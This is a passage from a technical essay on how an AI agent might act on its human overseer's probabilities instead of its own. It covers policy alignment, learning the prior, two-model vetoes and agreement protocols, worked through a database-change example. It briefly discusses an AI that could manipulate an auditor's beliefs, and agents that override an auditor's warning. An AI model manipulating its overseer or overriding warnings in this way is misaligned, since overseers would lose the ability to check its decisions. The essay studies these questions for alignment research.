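where P_H and U_H are the human's probabilities and utilities. The usual alternative is value learning, in which the agent learns what the human wants and pursues it using its own probabilities.

Value learning and policy alignment can conflict even if the agent has learned the human's utilities perfectly. In the essay's main example, a plan looks very good by the AI's probabilities and very bad by the human's, and the AI must decide before anyone can test who is right. A value learner carries out the plan, but a policy-aligned agent does not. With the database payoffs, the value learner calculates a gain of 0.5 and the policy-aligned agent calculates a loss of 1. The essay acknowledges that a good value learner might have set up safeguards against reaching this point, for instance because people want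 to be involved in big decisions about their future.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds the same gap in the assistance games used to study cooperation between humans and AI. In these games, the AI infers only the human's tastes and learns about the world independently of the human's beliefs, so the two can have the same tastes and still choose differently because their beliefs differ.

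A further argument for policy alignment is that we can't separate a person's probabilities from their utilities by observing their behaviour. Suppose one auditor puts the probability of loss at 0.40, and another puts it at 0.10 but gives six times as much weight to whatever happens if data is lost. The second auditor then assigns a loss a utility of −24 instead of −4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 to the first and 0.9 − 2.4 = −1.5 to the second. All of the second auditor's values are 1.5 times the first's, so the two will always make the same choices. A value learner that watched the first auditor and correctly inferred a utility of −4 would go ahead, because its own probability of loss is 0.10. If it instead assumed that she shared its probability, it would infer a utility of −24 and hold back. Policy alignment needs only the products of probability and utility, which are the same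 under both interpretations apart from the constant factor of 1.5.

### Whether human beliefs are good enough

Under the essay's formula, the agent does what the human would want it to do in the situation where it knows e. In most cases that amounts to using her probabilities updated on e, so her beliefs aren't frozen. This is the essay's reply to the objection that human probabilities are poor and that an AI's main advantage is having better ones. Suppose the agent has run a test the auditor doesn't know about, and the result was clean. If she would consider a clean result six times as probable for a safe change as for a destructive one, her odds of loss given the result are 2:18, a probability of 0.10. The agent therefore goes ahead, using her prior and her reading of the evidence without her having to see the test.

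The agent can also search through more plans than the overseer could. If she would trust some forecasting program more than herself, the agent can run it and act on its output.

This requires the overseer to have probabilities for whatever the agent observes. The essay acknowledges that the agent's evidence may be a large stream of data that humans can only partly understand. It suggests using a simplified description of the agent's policy, but calls this not entirely satisfactory. The agent must also use its own beliefs to estimate the overseer's. If it thinks she would say 0.15 when she would really say 0.40, it runs a change that she would have rejected. An agent that knows about a large disagreement will respect it, so the essay considers this less dangerous than value learning, but the agent first has to find out that the disagreement exists.

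### The winning lottery ticket

In the comments on *Policy Alignment*, one reader asks about an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how it knows them. The reader thinks the AI should buy the ticket, even though a human without that knowledge would prefer that it didn't.

Demski's answer depends on whether the human considers the AI well calibrated about lottery numbers. If she does, she will like the policy of buying tickets in such cases, so a policy-aligned AI will buy. If she considers it miscalibrated, she has no reason to want the ticket, or to build an AI that acts on beliefs she has good reason to think unreliable. Demski adds that even an AI with exactly the right probabilities would give people no reason to trust it if it couldn't justify them. They might reasonably take it to be overconfident and want to shut it down. The reader replies that an AI with the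 true probabilities and utilities would be good enough even if it couldn't justify itself, but doubts that anyone could build one in practice.

The two agree in more cases than the example suggests, because buying a lottery ticket requires very little trust in the AI. If the ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, a human who gives the AI even one chance in 100,000 of being right values the ticket at $10. But she would approve a policy of making database changes whenever the agent is confident only if she thought at least 80% of those changes were safe. Policy alignment therefore gives an unproven agent more freedom when its mistakes would do less harm.

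If the AI explains its numbers and persuades the human that they are right, her probabilities change. The reader objects that policy alignment then aims at something the AI can manipulate. Judging actions by her present probabilities would remove the incentive to change them. But another commenter points out that, by those probabilities, any particular answer the AI might give her is unlikely to be correct, so the AI might never tell her anything. Demski promised to try to write up a proof that the AI could still give her answers.

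A third commenter thinks the answer depends on what probabilities are. If there is a correct prior, an AI should use its greater intelligence to find it. If a prior expresses how much someone cares about each possible world, the AI should use the human's. Demski replied that he accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, which chooses policies using a fixed prior. He said he did not entirely accept that theory.

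### Learning the prior

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a way to get a human's probabilities given evidence that no human could read. A neural network trained on past data has an implicit prior that depends on details of its training, such as a preference for small weights. Christiano considers it a safety problem that this prior affects the network's answers when it is given new kinds of questions. He wants to use machine learning for the search but take the prior from the human.

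The search looks for Z, a few pages of background assumptions about the subject. People answer two kinds of question about a candidate Z: how plausible it is before looking at the data, and what they would predict about a single case if they took it as true. A model f learns to imitate these predictions. The best Z maximises

log Prior(Z) + sum over past cases of log f(outcome, given the case and Z).

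This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The first term is the human's prior, and the second measures how well Z fits the data. Since people look at one case at a time, nobody has to read the whole record.

For example, under one candidate, a tenth of all database changes lose data. Under another, changes with even ticket numbers lose data a fifth of the time and those with odd numbers never do. The record might cover 20 changes, half with even ticket numbers, and contain two losses, both with even numbers. The second candidate fits this record about 4.5 times better, so a search for fit alone would choose it. But if the auditor finds it a hundred times less plausible than the first, the method chooses the first. If the pattern continued to 100 changes, the second would fit about 1,800 times better, enough to outweigh her doubts. The method gives the verdict she would have reached if she had been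 able to study the record herself.

Once the search has found a good Z, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns from their answers to answer the rest in the same way. The network never has to generalize from old questions to a new kind, because its training examples come from the same pool as the questions it has to answer.

Christiano himself noted that finding Z may be much harder than training a network directly, and that the resulting forecasts would be worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on the data. To improve the forecasts, he suggested letting Z grow to the size of a library. AI systems would then debate what follows from it, citing small parts that a human could judge. But the human must also judge how plausible the whole library is. If a thousand statements are independent and each has a probability of 0.99, the probability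 that they are all true is about 0.00004. If they all follow from a few shared assumptions, that probability could be close to 0.99. A person who reads only a few statements at a time can't easily tell which case applies.

Other researchers replied that a random sample does not rule out rare disasters. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that has a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time, and that is trained on N answers and then used for 10N more. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and then a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the method controls only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution. Another commenter asked how anyone could rely on a training process with an untrustworthy prior to learn a trustworthy one, since whatever corrupts the first could corrupt the second.

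Christiano later became less optimistic. He wrote that to compete with an ordinary network, Z would have to look quite a lot like the network's weights, which people can't read. He wondered whether the proposal was in some sense just a reframing of the original problem. The proposal clearly describes what it would mean for an agent to reason from its overseer's prior, but it doesn't yet provide a practical way to build such an agent.

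### Whose prior to judge the agent by

Even if an agent chooses by its own probabilities, assessing the result also requires a prior. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this should be the designer's prior. The designer builds in the agent's initial beliefs, which researchers often treat as the prior, so those beliefs are part of the product, and it makes little sense to test a product against one of its own components.

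The database case shows why. Suppose an agent runs every change. This policy is worth 0.5 per change by the agent's own probability of 0.10, but it would be worth 0.95 if the agent's prior were 0.01. Agents with this policy therefore score higher by their own priors the more they underestimate the danger. If the policy is judged by a designer's probability of 0.40, it is worth −1 per change, whatever the agent believes.

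Marklund and colleagues use this standard to define degrees of catastrophe. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is that of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

If the baseline has a value of 0 and a ruined database, at −4, stands in for the orthogonal value, then a policy with a value of −1 under the overseer's probabilities is a quarter of the way from the baseline to catastrophe. Under the agent's own prior, the same policy is better than the baseline and raises no concern.

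This is a standard for judging policies, and it doesn't require the agent to act on the designer's probabilities. Suppose the designer expects 40% of changes to destroy data but believes that the agent classifies 95% of both safe and destructive changes correctly. Letting the agent decide is worth 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.49 by the designer's prior. So a designer can approve of an agent that acts on its own credences, as with total trust, if there is good reason to think those credences are accurate.

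The standard also inherits the developer's mistakes. A developer who puts the probability of loss at 0.15 would assign a value of 0.25 to the policy of running every change, while an auditor who puts it at 0.40 would assign the same policy a value of −1. Marklund and colleagues allow the assessor to be a third party, which helps if the developer is too optimistic, but someone still has to choose the assessor.

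### Requiring both models to approve

One commenter on *Policy Alignment* proposed a practical compromise in which the AI pursues human goals using its own beliefs, but asks for clarification whenever its choice differs too much from what the human would approve. A stricter version keeps both sets of probabilities and lets the agent act only if the action is acceptable under both. In the database case, the change is acceptable at the agent's probability of 0.10 but not at the auditor's 0.40, so the agent does not make it. If the auditor had said 0.15, the change would have been acceptable under both.

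This rule protects against both failures of the hybrid. The agent no longer runs the fast script it knows is flawed, because the script is unacceptable under the agent's own probabilities. If the auditor's model includes permissions, the agent also doesn't run a change that looks safe only because its own model omits them. The rule fails when both models have the same gap.

Before the auditor reports, going ahead is worth 0.5 by the agent's probabilities and 0.33 by the hybrid, so both calculations favour it over holding back. Only the hybrid puts asking higher, at 0.63. The rule therefore has to make asking the default and let the agent skip it only if both calculations favour skipping it.

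Under this rule, the agent will hold back from some safe actions. This forgoes an expected gain of 0.5 per change if the agent's 0.10 is correct, and avoids an expected loss of 1 per change if the auditor's 0.40 is correct. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of being right.

Over many changes, the loss depends on how often the agent and the overseer err. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 changes are safe, that the agent and the overseer each wrongly reject 10% of the safe changes and wrongly accept 20% of the unsafe ones, and that their errors are independent.

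| Who must approve | Safe changes run | Destructive changes run | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 810 | 20 | 730 |
| Both parties | 729 | 4 | 713 |

The second approval prevents 16 losses but stops 81 safe changes, so at these payoffs it does slightly more harm than good. It becomes worthwhile once a loss is more than about 5.1 times as large as the gain from a safe change. The rule therefore suits rare, irreversible actions, but it would block too many safe changes if applied to routine ones.

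Requiring approval under both models also depends on having a safe option to fall back on. Holding back is worth 0 under both models here, but if the change fixed a security hole, doing nothing would carry its own risk. One model might then favour the change and the other favour waiting, so neither choice would have both approvals. Maximality, a common rule for choosing with a set of probabilities, doesn't settle this either. As Molinari defines it, an option is admissible unless some other option is better under every probability in the set. With 0.10 and 0.40 in the set, going ahead and holding back are both admissible, so the designers have to supply the preference for holding back.

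A veto also never weakens, however badly the model behind it predicts. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes an alternative for an agent that serves two people with different beliefs. The agent follows a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would look better to both people. When their beliefs differ, a policy that gives each person's utilities a fixed weight generally isn't Pareto-optimal. Instead, the agent gives more and more priority to the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes, as though the two had made a bet. Both can accept this in advance because each expects their own beliefs to predict better.

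If the agent's own model and the auditor's took the place of the two people, with the same payoffs and equal initial weights, the agent would first act on a 0.25 probability of loss and hold back. Suppose it then watched someone else make two similar changes without loss. Its own model gave each of these results a probability of 0.9 and the auditor's gave 0.6, so the weights would become 9:4. The agent would now act on a 0.19 probability of loss and go ahead. Two safe changes in a row would happen 36% of the time even if the auditor were right, so her warning loses influence very quickly. Designers could give her a larger initial weight, but a long enough run of safe changes would still reduce it.

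Keeping a set of probabilities can also give the agent a reason not to ask. Molinari shows that Good's theorem fails for such sets, using a fair coin whose sides someone has relabelled according to a fact the observer doesn't know. Seeing the coin land then turns a probability of exactly one half for heads into a range from 0 to 1. The database agent can face the same problem with only two models. Both give a 0.15 probability of loss, so the change has an expected value of 0.25 on each. A status light is equally likely to be red or green. On one model, red raises the probability of loss to 0.25 and green lowers it to 0.05, and on the other the effects are reversed. Whichever colour the agent sees, making the change will then be worse than holding back on one of the models, so the agent will hold back and get 0. On both models, therefore, looking is worse than making the change without looking.

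An auditor's report could have the same effect if it meant different things under the two models. The agent can avoid the problem by seeking approval for a whole plan in advance. A plan to look at the light and go ahead regardless of its colour is worth 0.25 under both models, so looking no longer makes the agent worse off. But the agent then has to keep to the plan even after going ahead has become a bad choice under one of the models.

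## Exchanging estimates until the two agree

In most of the methods described so far, information flows only from the auditor to the agent. If she also heard the agent's probability, she might revise hers, and the agent would learn more about her evidence from the revision. They could keep taking turns updating on each other's latest estimate until their numbers match. As with Dietrich's formula, neither has to disclose any evidence.

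### A conversation about one change

Suppose the agent has examined the script and knows whether it expects tables in an old format, expects a new format, or is faulty. The auditor has examined the table and knows whether it uses the old format, uses the new one, or accepts both. They start with the same prior, in which all nine combinations are equally probable, and they agree on the probability of data loss for each combination.

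| | Old-format table | New-format table | Table accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script expects old format | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Script expects new format | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Script is faulty | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each row is a cell of the agent's information partition, and each column is a cell of the auditor's. The script actually expects the old format, and the table uses the new one. Before they talk, the agent averages across its row and gets 0.10, and the auditor averages down her column and gets 0.40.

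1. The agent announces 0.10. With a faulty script it would have announced 0.90, so the auditor rules out the bottom row. Only 0.30 and 0 remain in her column, and her probability falls to 0.15.
2. The auditor announces 0.15. If the table accepted both formats, she would have announced 0, so the agent rules out the right-hand column. Only 0 and 0.30 remain in its row, and its probability rises to 0.15.
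3. The agent announces 0.15. It would have announced the same number if the script expected the new format, so the auditor learns nothing and stays at 0.15.

The first two messages each make the listener's partition finer. The auditor couldn't tell any of the three kinds of script apart before the agent spoke, but afterwards she can tell a faulty script from the other two. The third message refines nothing, and the conversation ends. Both parties now favour going ahead, although the table gives a probability of 0.30 for this particular script and table.

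Aumann's theorem explains why the two probabilities had to agree. After the third message, it is common knowledge that the truth is one of the four combinations at the top left. The agent's probability is 0.15 in both remaining rows, so the average over the four combinations must be 0.15. The auditor's probability is also the same in both remaining columns, so the average must equal her probability too. With a single prior, the four combinations have only one average, so the two probabilities must be equal.

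### How many messages it takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such a conversation always ends if the number of possible states is finite. It might still take absurdly long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected to find that it could, and that this was why honest, rational people continue to disagree. Instead, Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two parties with a common prior will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

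1 / (δε²)

messages. If the agent and the auditor want to be within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.9, they need at most 1,000 messages. To be within a quarter of each other with probability three quarters, they need at most 64. The bound doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

The proof tracks the square of the estimates, averaged over the prior. When a listener updates on an announced estimate, the average square of the listener's new estimate exceeds that of the announced one by the average squared gap between the two. In the conversation above, the average square rises from 0.277 for the agent's opening estimate to 0.280 for the auditor's reply. As long as the two parties differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². Since no estimate exceeds 1, the average square can't either, which limits the number of messages.

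The messages can also be very short. Aaronson gets a bound of the same order when each party says only whether its estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with that of an outsider who has heard nothing but the conversation.

Unlike most people in an argument, a perfect Bayesian who announces an estimate should expect the other's next estimate to equal it on average. After announcing 0.10, the agent in the example expects the auditor to answer 0.15 with probability two thirds and 0 with probability one third, which averages 0.10. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. She should expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90%. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that expects its auditor to stay near 0.40 whatever the agent says.

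Another limitation, which matters more for oversight, is that the probability of 1 − δ is calculated from the parties' shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one that both considered extremely improbable, in which case the bound gives no guarantee.

### Knowing what the other could have seen

The auditor could learn from the agent's estimate of 0.10 only because she knew the agent would have reported 0.90 if the script had been faulty. In general, each party has to know the other's initial information partition, and therefore what the other would have announced in every possible state of the world. Aaronson points out that the messages are useless without that knowledge.

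The usual defence is that a complete description of the world includes what everyone in it knows. Aaronson adopts this defence but raises a difficulty he doesn't resolve. If two brains store n bits each, one of them would seem to need more than n bits to reason about every state the other could be in. He suggests that in practice only a small part of each brain is relevant to the topic being discussed.

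The assumption is less realistic for an AI agent than for its auditor. Developers can run copies of the agent on different inputs and record what it reports, but the agent can't do the same with the auditor. It therefore needs a model of her, as it did when it conditioned on a single report.

### Where different priors come from

Aumann's theorem and Aaronson's bound both assume a common prior, which the agent and the auditor in this problem lack. Aaronson recounts an argument by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that differing priors themselves need explaining. If something such as their teachers or careers made two people's priors differ, they had the same prior before then, and the difference is really one of later experience. Tracing differences back far enough leaves only causes such as genes. But someone who learns that they would hold the opposite opinion if their genes were different has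 little reason to be confident in their opinion.

The argument is easier to apply to a trained model, because its developers know much of what produced its prior. Suppose they train the same network twice from different random starting weights, and one copy puts the probability of loss at 0.05 while the other puts it at 0.15. Neither copy has a reason to prefer its own number. If the numbers differ instead because one copy also trained on reports of database failures, that copy's prior contains evidence the other lacks, and the other should learn from it.

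This gives the agent a reason not to favour 0.10 merely because it is the agent's own estimate. It gives the auditor the same reason to doubt her 0.40, but it doesn't determine which prior they should share.

### Starting from different priors

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to do without the common prior. In his framework, N parties discuss M questions, each of which has at most D possible states, and each party has its own prior. The prior distance ν measures how far two parties are from sharing one:

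ν = the smallest possible value of |P₁ − p| + |P₂ − p|,

where P₁ and P₂ are the two priors, p is any candidate for a shared prior, and the bars mean adding up the absolute differences over all states. For two definite priors, this is just the sum of the differences between them. If the agent and the auditor started at 0.10 and 0.40, their prior distance is 0.30 for loss plus 0.30 for no loss, or 0.60.

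The parties agree if, on every question, the estimates of any two of them differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Each calculates its estimate from its own prior and whatever it has learned. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is

O(MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)),

where O means that the true bound is at most some constant multiple of this for large values. For two parties and one question, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, simplifies this to O(D + 1/(ε²δ²)).

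The important change from Aaronson's bound is D, the number of possible states. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But if thirty yes-or-no features describe the possible states, D is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Sending that many messages at one per second would take 34 years. With twenty features, it would take about twelve days.

The parties need so many messages because they must reach a common prior before they can use Aaronson's method. They exchange estimates, and each party uses the estimates it receives to rule out states, until a single prior is consistent with what all of them believe. They then adopt that prior and use Aaronson's method. The number of useful messages in this stage is limited because D states can be separated from one another only a finite number of times.

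Nayebi's proof assumes that parties who still disagree will soon send a message that surprises someone and so rules out some states. That is true with a common prior, but hard to accept in general. Suppose the agent and the auditor have no private information and start with priors of 0.10 and 0.40. Each announcement then reveals the speaker's prior and nothing about the database, so they can repeat their numbers forever without ruling anything out. The bound therefore seems to hold only if the parties have enough private information to overcome their priors. In the extreme case, they reveal so much that both know the true state, and their priors no longer matter.

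Nayebi also proves lower bounds, measured in bits instead of messages. Each holds for some worst-case choice of questions and priors and leaves out a constant factor.

| Kind of conversation | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Any | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Final beliefs are closer together than the priors | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Parties first build a common prior, and each bit shifts beliefs by a limited factor | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

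For the agent and the auditor, with one question, ε at 0.1 and thirty features, the formula in the top row gives about 13 bits and the one in the bottom row about 2.6 billion. The larger figure applies to parties who insist on building a common prior first. The results don't rule out a much quicker way for two parties to settle one question. But with any method, the number of bits needed grows with the number of questions and with the square of the number of parties. Nayebi concludes that people should try to align AI systems with a small set of agreed objectives, not with every human value.

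### Limited computation and noisy messages

So far the parties have had unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers parties who can only work out the quantity of interest for a given state and draw random samples from one another's priors. They use these samples to estimate what the others expect, so their estimates contain small errors. If an estimate lies close to the line between "medium" and "high", a small error can make a party send the wrong word and mislead the listener. Nayebi adopts Aaronson's solution, in which the parties add random noise to their messages so that a small error only slightly changes the chance of sending each one.

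Nayebi's bound on the time this takes is exponential in the number of states. Even without the part that grows with the number of states, his formula gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits for two parties who already share a prior, with ε and δ at one half and a lenient standard for how closely the parties must resemble perfect Bayesians. The number of atoms in the universe has about 80 digits. This figure for the steps is an upper bound for one particular method, so it doesn't show that bounded parties need that long.

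Nayebi's lower bound for sampling methods is more informative. In some cases where the two priors are only ν apart, the parties must still draw at least about 1/ν samples before sending a message. If the agent and the auditor differed only over a roughly one-in-a-million failure, which is the kind auditors often worry about, they might need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi recommends looking for disagreement in the parts of the state space that matter most for safety, because uniform sampling will probably miss it.

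### Track records in place of a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a requirement about track records. For each case in a long series, a model and a human exchange estimates until they agree, and then learn the outcome. Both must satisfy conversation calibration, which means that in each round a party's estimates must match the actual frequencies, even among only those cases in which the other party had just given a particular number. For example, suppose that for a hundred changes the agent gives a 0.10 probability that the change will destroy data, and the auditor answers with 0.40. The auditor's answers are calibrated if about forty of those changes do destroy data.

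This is enough to end large disagreements eventually. In those hundred cases, the agent's 0.10 has an average squared error of 0.33, and the auditor's 0.40 has an average squared error of 0.24. Her reply reduces the error by 0.09, the square of the gap between the two estimates. Every calibrated reply that differs widely from the previous estimate has a similar effect, and the error can't fall below zero, so the number of such replies is limited. Collina and colleagues prove that, over a long enough series of cases, the two parties' estimates come within ε of each other in at most about 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 rounds, which matches Aaronson's figure. The parties' final estimates are also more accurate on average than either party's first ones, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

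Neither party needs to know the other's prior or information partition. A Bayesian whose prior is correct satisfies the condition automatically, so the result includes Aaronson's as a special case. Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that satisfies the condition, whichever party it exchanges estimates with.

The method needs a very long record. For an arbitrary model, the number of cases that guarantees the result grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is about a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1, before any constant factor. The parties also have to see the outcomes, so the method suits routine database changes much better than disasters that happen once. The auditor must be calibrated too. An auditor who says 0.40 before every change isn't calibrated unless 40% of changes lose data, and no adjustment to the agent can make up for a miscalibrated auditor.

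An auditor who dislikes giving probabilities can recommend actions instead. The parties then stop when each considers the other's recommendation to be within ε of the best available action. This takes about 1/(εδ) rounds in most cases, or 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1.

### Agreement without accuracy

In the conversation about formats, the agent and the auditor agreed on a probability of loss of 0.15 and went ahead, which is worth 0.25 at that probability. Had they told each other the two formats, they would have known that the probability was 0.30 and that going ahead was worth −0.5. Over all four combinations that remained possible, acting on 0.15 is worth an average of 0.25 per change. Acting on the combined evidence is worth an average of 0.5, because the parties would go ahead only when the formats matched. More rounds of exchanging estimates wouldn't help, because knowing only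 one format doesn't change the probability of loss, so both parties would keep reporting 0.15.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the purest case of this kind. Alice and Bob each see one random bit and want to know whether the two bits differ. Both put the probability at one half before either has spoken, so they already agree, but they would be certain of the answer if they shared their bits.

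Collina and colleagues then identify a condition under which exchanging predictions does make good use of both parties' information. Whenever a predictor using both parties' information beats a constant guess, some predictor using only one party's information must also beat it, at least slightly. If this holds, and each party meets a stricter version of conversation calibration, they end up predicting as well as the best predictor in a chosen class that has access to all the information. They also prove that two Bayesians with any common prior will agree on an estimate at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined information. That guarantee doesn't help with the formats, because among the four remaining combinations, no linear function of the two formats does better than always predicting 0.15.

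The same problem affects agreement about actions. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that parties can agree on what to do and still choose badly, even when perfect communication would have given them nearly the highest possible payoff. Agreement is a better sign of a good decision in games of low complexity, as the paper defines it.

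What the parties exchange also matters. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example in which exchanging probabilities uses all the information and exchanging actions wastes most of it. There are three facts, a, b and c, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice knows a and c, and Bob knows b. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is

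0.50 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc.

Suppose that a and c are +1 and b is −1. Alice begins with 0.70, since the terms she can't calculate average to zero. Bob infers that a is +1 and replies with 0.55. Alice infers that b is −1 and arrives at 0.45, so the better answer is "no". If they exchange only answers, both say "yes". Bob would also have said "yes" if b were +1, because his estimate would have been 0.85, so Alice learns nothing about b and they settle on "yes". Exchanging only answers leads them to the worse choice in a quarter of all cases.

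This advantage depends on the probabilities meaning what they appear to mean. If Bob exaggerates, or lets Alice's last number pull his own towards it, she may draw the wrong conclusion about b. If the distortion is consistent, she can learn to correct for it from a record of past outcomes. Shi and colleagues tried this with pairs of language models that saw different views of the same maze. When the models stated probabilities in words, they often did no better than when they just proposed moves. Correcting the stated probabilities for their systematic errors consistently improved the results.

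### Learning from the same data

Two parties can also come to agree without discussing their estimates, if they watch the same events for long enough. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this merging of opinions in 1962. Suppose two people's priors give positive probability to exactly the same events, and both see the same endless series of observations. Their predictions about the rest of the series will then converge, and each is certain of this in advance.

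For example, the agent might begin as if it had already seen one loss in ten changes, and the auditor as if she had seen four in ten. After n more changes that both observe, of which k lose data, their probabilities of loss are

(1 + k) / (10 + n) and (4 + k) / (10 + n).

After n changes, the gap between their estimates is 3/(10 + n), however many of them lose data. It starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.05 after 50 changes and 0.01 after 290. If five of the first 50 changes lose data, the agent's estimate is 0.10 and the auditor's is 0.15, and both would go ahead with the next change without anyone having to decide whose prior was better. But the theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and other priors can take far longer. It also doesn't apply if one party assigns zero probability to something the other considers possible.

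One proposal for aligning AI systems that generate text relies on this theorem. It concerns developers whose expectations of a system differ from its actual behaviour. If a developer who is very good at spotting false statements in text that people write trains a system to produce text that seems true to them, it may still produce kinds of false statements that they don't recognise. This wouldn't happen if the developer and the system gave the same probabilities to the same texts. Both learn from a great deal of human language, so the hope is that their probabilities would merge, as long as the untrained network and the developer's infant brain started out treating the same texts as possible.

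The proposal expresses uncertainty about whether anyone can arrange this. Language models were already much better than people at predicting the next word, so the two had clearly not merged completely. A more modest aim is agreement about simple features of a text, such as whether it seems right to the developer and whether it is true. These two features have only four combinations, and it is easy to choose a prior that gives each some probability. Most useful tasks involve more complicated features, though, and the proposal suggests that these need a better theory. Agents that act in the world raise a further problem, because a developer's expectations come mostly from observing events and may be a poor guide to what happens when an agent intervenes.

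## When the two divide the possibilities differently

Two parties can exchange estimates only about something they both track. The agent and the auditor both track data loss, but the agent also separates losses by cause, and the auditor might not. Even if each fully understands the other's categories, a probability for one set doesn't translate directly into probabilities for the other. This affects every method of using the auditor's 0.40.

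### One finding, two answers

Suppose the auditor tries the change on a copy of the database, and the trial stops with an error. She and the agent agree that this happens in 90% of trials if the script is faulty, in 20% if the permissions are wrong, and in 6% if no loss is coming. She updates on the error but reports only her new probability of loss, 0.40.

| | Faulty script | Wrong permissions | No loss |
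|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the error | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Auditor's prior | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Auditor's posterior | 0.379 | 0.021 | 0.600 |
| Agent's prior | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Agent's correct posterior | 0.205 | 0.182 | 0.614 |

If the agent knew what the auditor had found, then by Bayes' rule its credences should be in the proportions 0.018 to 0.016 to 0.054, which would raise its credence in loss from 0.10 to 0.386.

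But the agent has only the report. If it knows that she started at 0.05, it can divide out her prior odds, which gives the same ratio of 12.67 as before and leads to the same credence of 0.585. That credence is far too high, even though the agent knows her prior for loss exactly and shares her view of the evidence.

The mistake is to treat "loss" as a single hypothesis. How probable the error is, given a loss, depends on which cause is more likely to be behind the loss:

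P(error given loss) = w × 0.90 + (1 − w) × 0.20,

where w is the script's share of the probability of loss. The auditor's w is 0.8, so for her the error has a probability of 0.76 given a loss, which is 12.67 times 0.06. The agent's w is 0.2, so its figures are 0.34 and 5.67. When the agent uses her ratio, it takes on her opinion about which cause is more common along with her evidence.

This is the aggregation paradox. If some members of a category predict the evidence better than others, the category's likelihood ratio depends partly on the prior probabilities someone gives those members, so people with different priors may not share the ratio. An agent with a credence of 0.10 in loss should move to 0.27 if it attributes every loss to permissions, and to 0.625 if it attributes every loss to scripts. The two parties can even move in opposite directions. If only 3% of trials with wrong permissions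 produced the error, seeing the error would still raise the auditor's credence in loss, but it would lower the credence of an agent that attributed 99% of losses to permissions.

The agent also can't simply multiply ratios for a grouped category. Suppose one auditor gets a result that is a hundredth as probable if the script is faulty as it is otherwise, and a second auditor gets an equally strong result about the permissions. If the agent updates on each cause separately, it should lower its credence in loss to about 0.001. But if both auditors attribute 80% of the probability of loss to the script and each reports a single ratio for loss, those ratios are 0.208 and 0.802. Multiplying them leaves the agent at 0.018, which is sixteen times too high, because the two results are independent given the cause of the loss but not given only that there is a loss.

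### Blaming the wrong cause

The agent holds back whether its credence in loss is 0.585 or 0.386, so the error does not change that decision. The error matters more if the agent can repair something first. Jeffrey's rule divides the new credence in loss between the causes in their old proportions, which gives the script 0.117 and the permissions 0.468. The correct values are 0.205 and 0.182.

Suppose the agent has time to fix either the permissions or the script, but not both. It fixes the permissions, believing that this leaves a risk of 0.117 and makes going ahead worth 0.42. The remaining risk is actually 0.205, so going ahead is worth slightly less than zero. If it had fixed the script instead, the remaining risk would have been 0.182 and going ahead would have been worth about 0.09.

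Starting from the correct total of 0.386 wouldn't have helped, because Jeffrey's rule would still have assigned four fifths of it to wrong permissions. Pettigrew and Weisberg's condition for using the rule isn't met, because the error is 4.5 times as probable with a faulty script as with wrong permissions, which makes the report evidence about the cause as well as about loss.

An agent that defers makes a worse mistake. It adopts the auditor's 0.40 probability of loss but attributes only 0.08 of that to the script, so it fixes the permissions and goes ahead. The auditor puts the remaining risk at 0.379, which makes going ahead worth −0.9. She considers this almost as bad as ignoring her warning, even though the agent accepted her probability in full.

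The same problem affects an agent that acts on her probabilities while keeping its own, because it needs her probability for every outcome that its options can change. Exchanging estimates doesn't remove the problem, because the two can agree on a 0.40 probability of loss and still disagree about what to repair.

Pooling rules differ in how much the choice of categories affects the result. If the auditor reports her probabilities for all three possibilities, the agent can pool them one by one and then add up the results for the possibilities that involve loss.

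| Rule | Pooling loss directly | Pooling the three possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric | 0.214 | 0.148 |
| Multiplicative | 0.069 | 0.017 |

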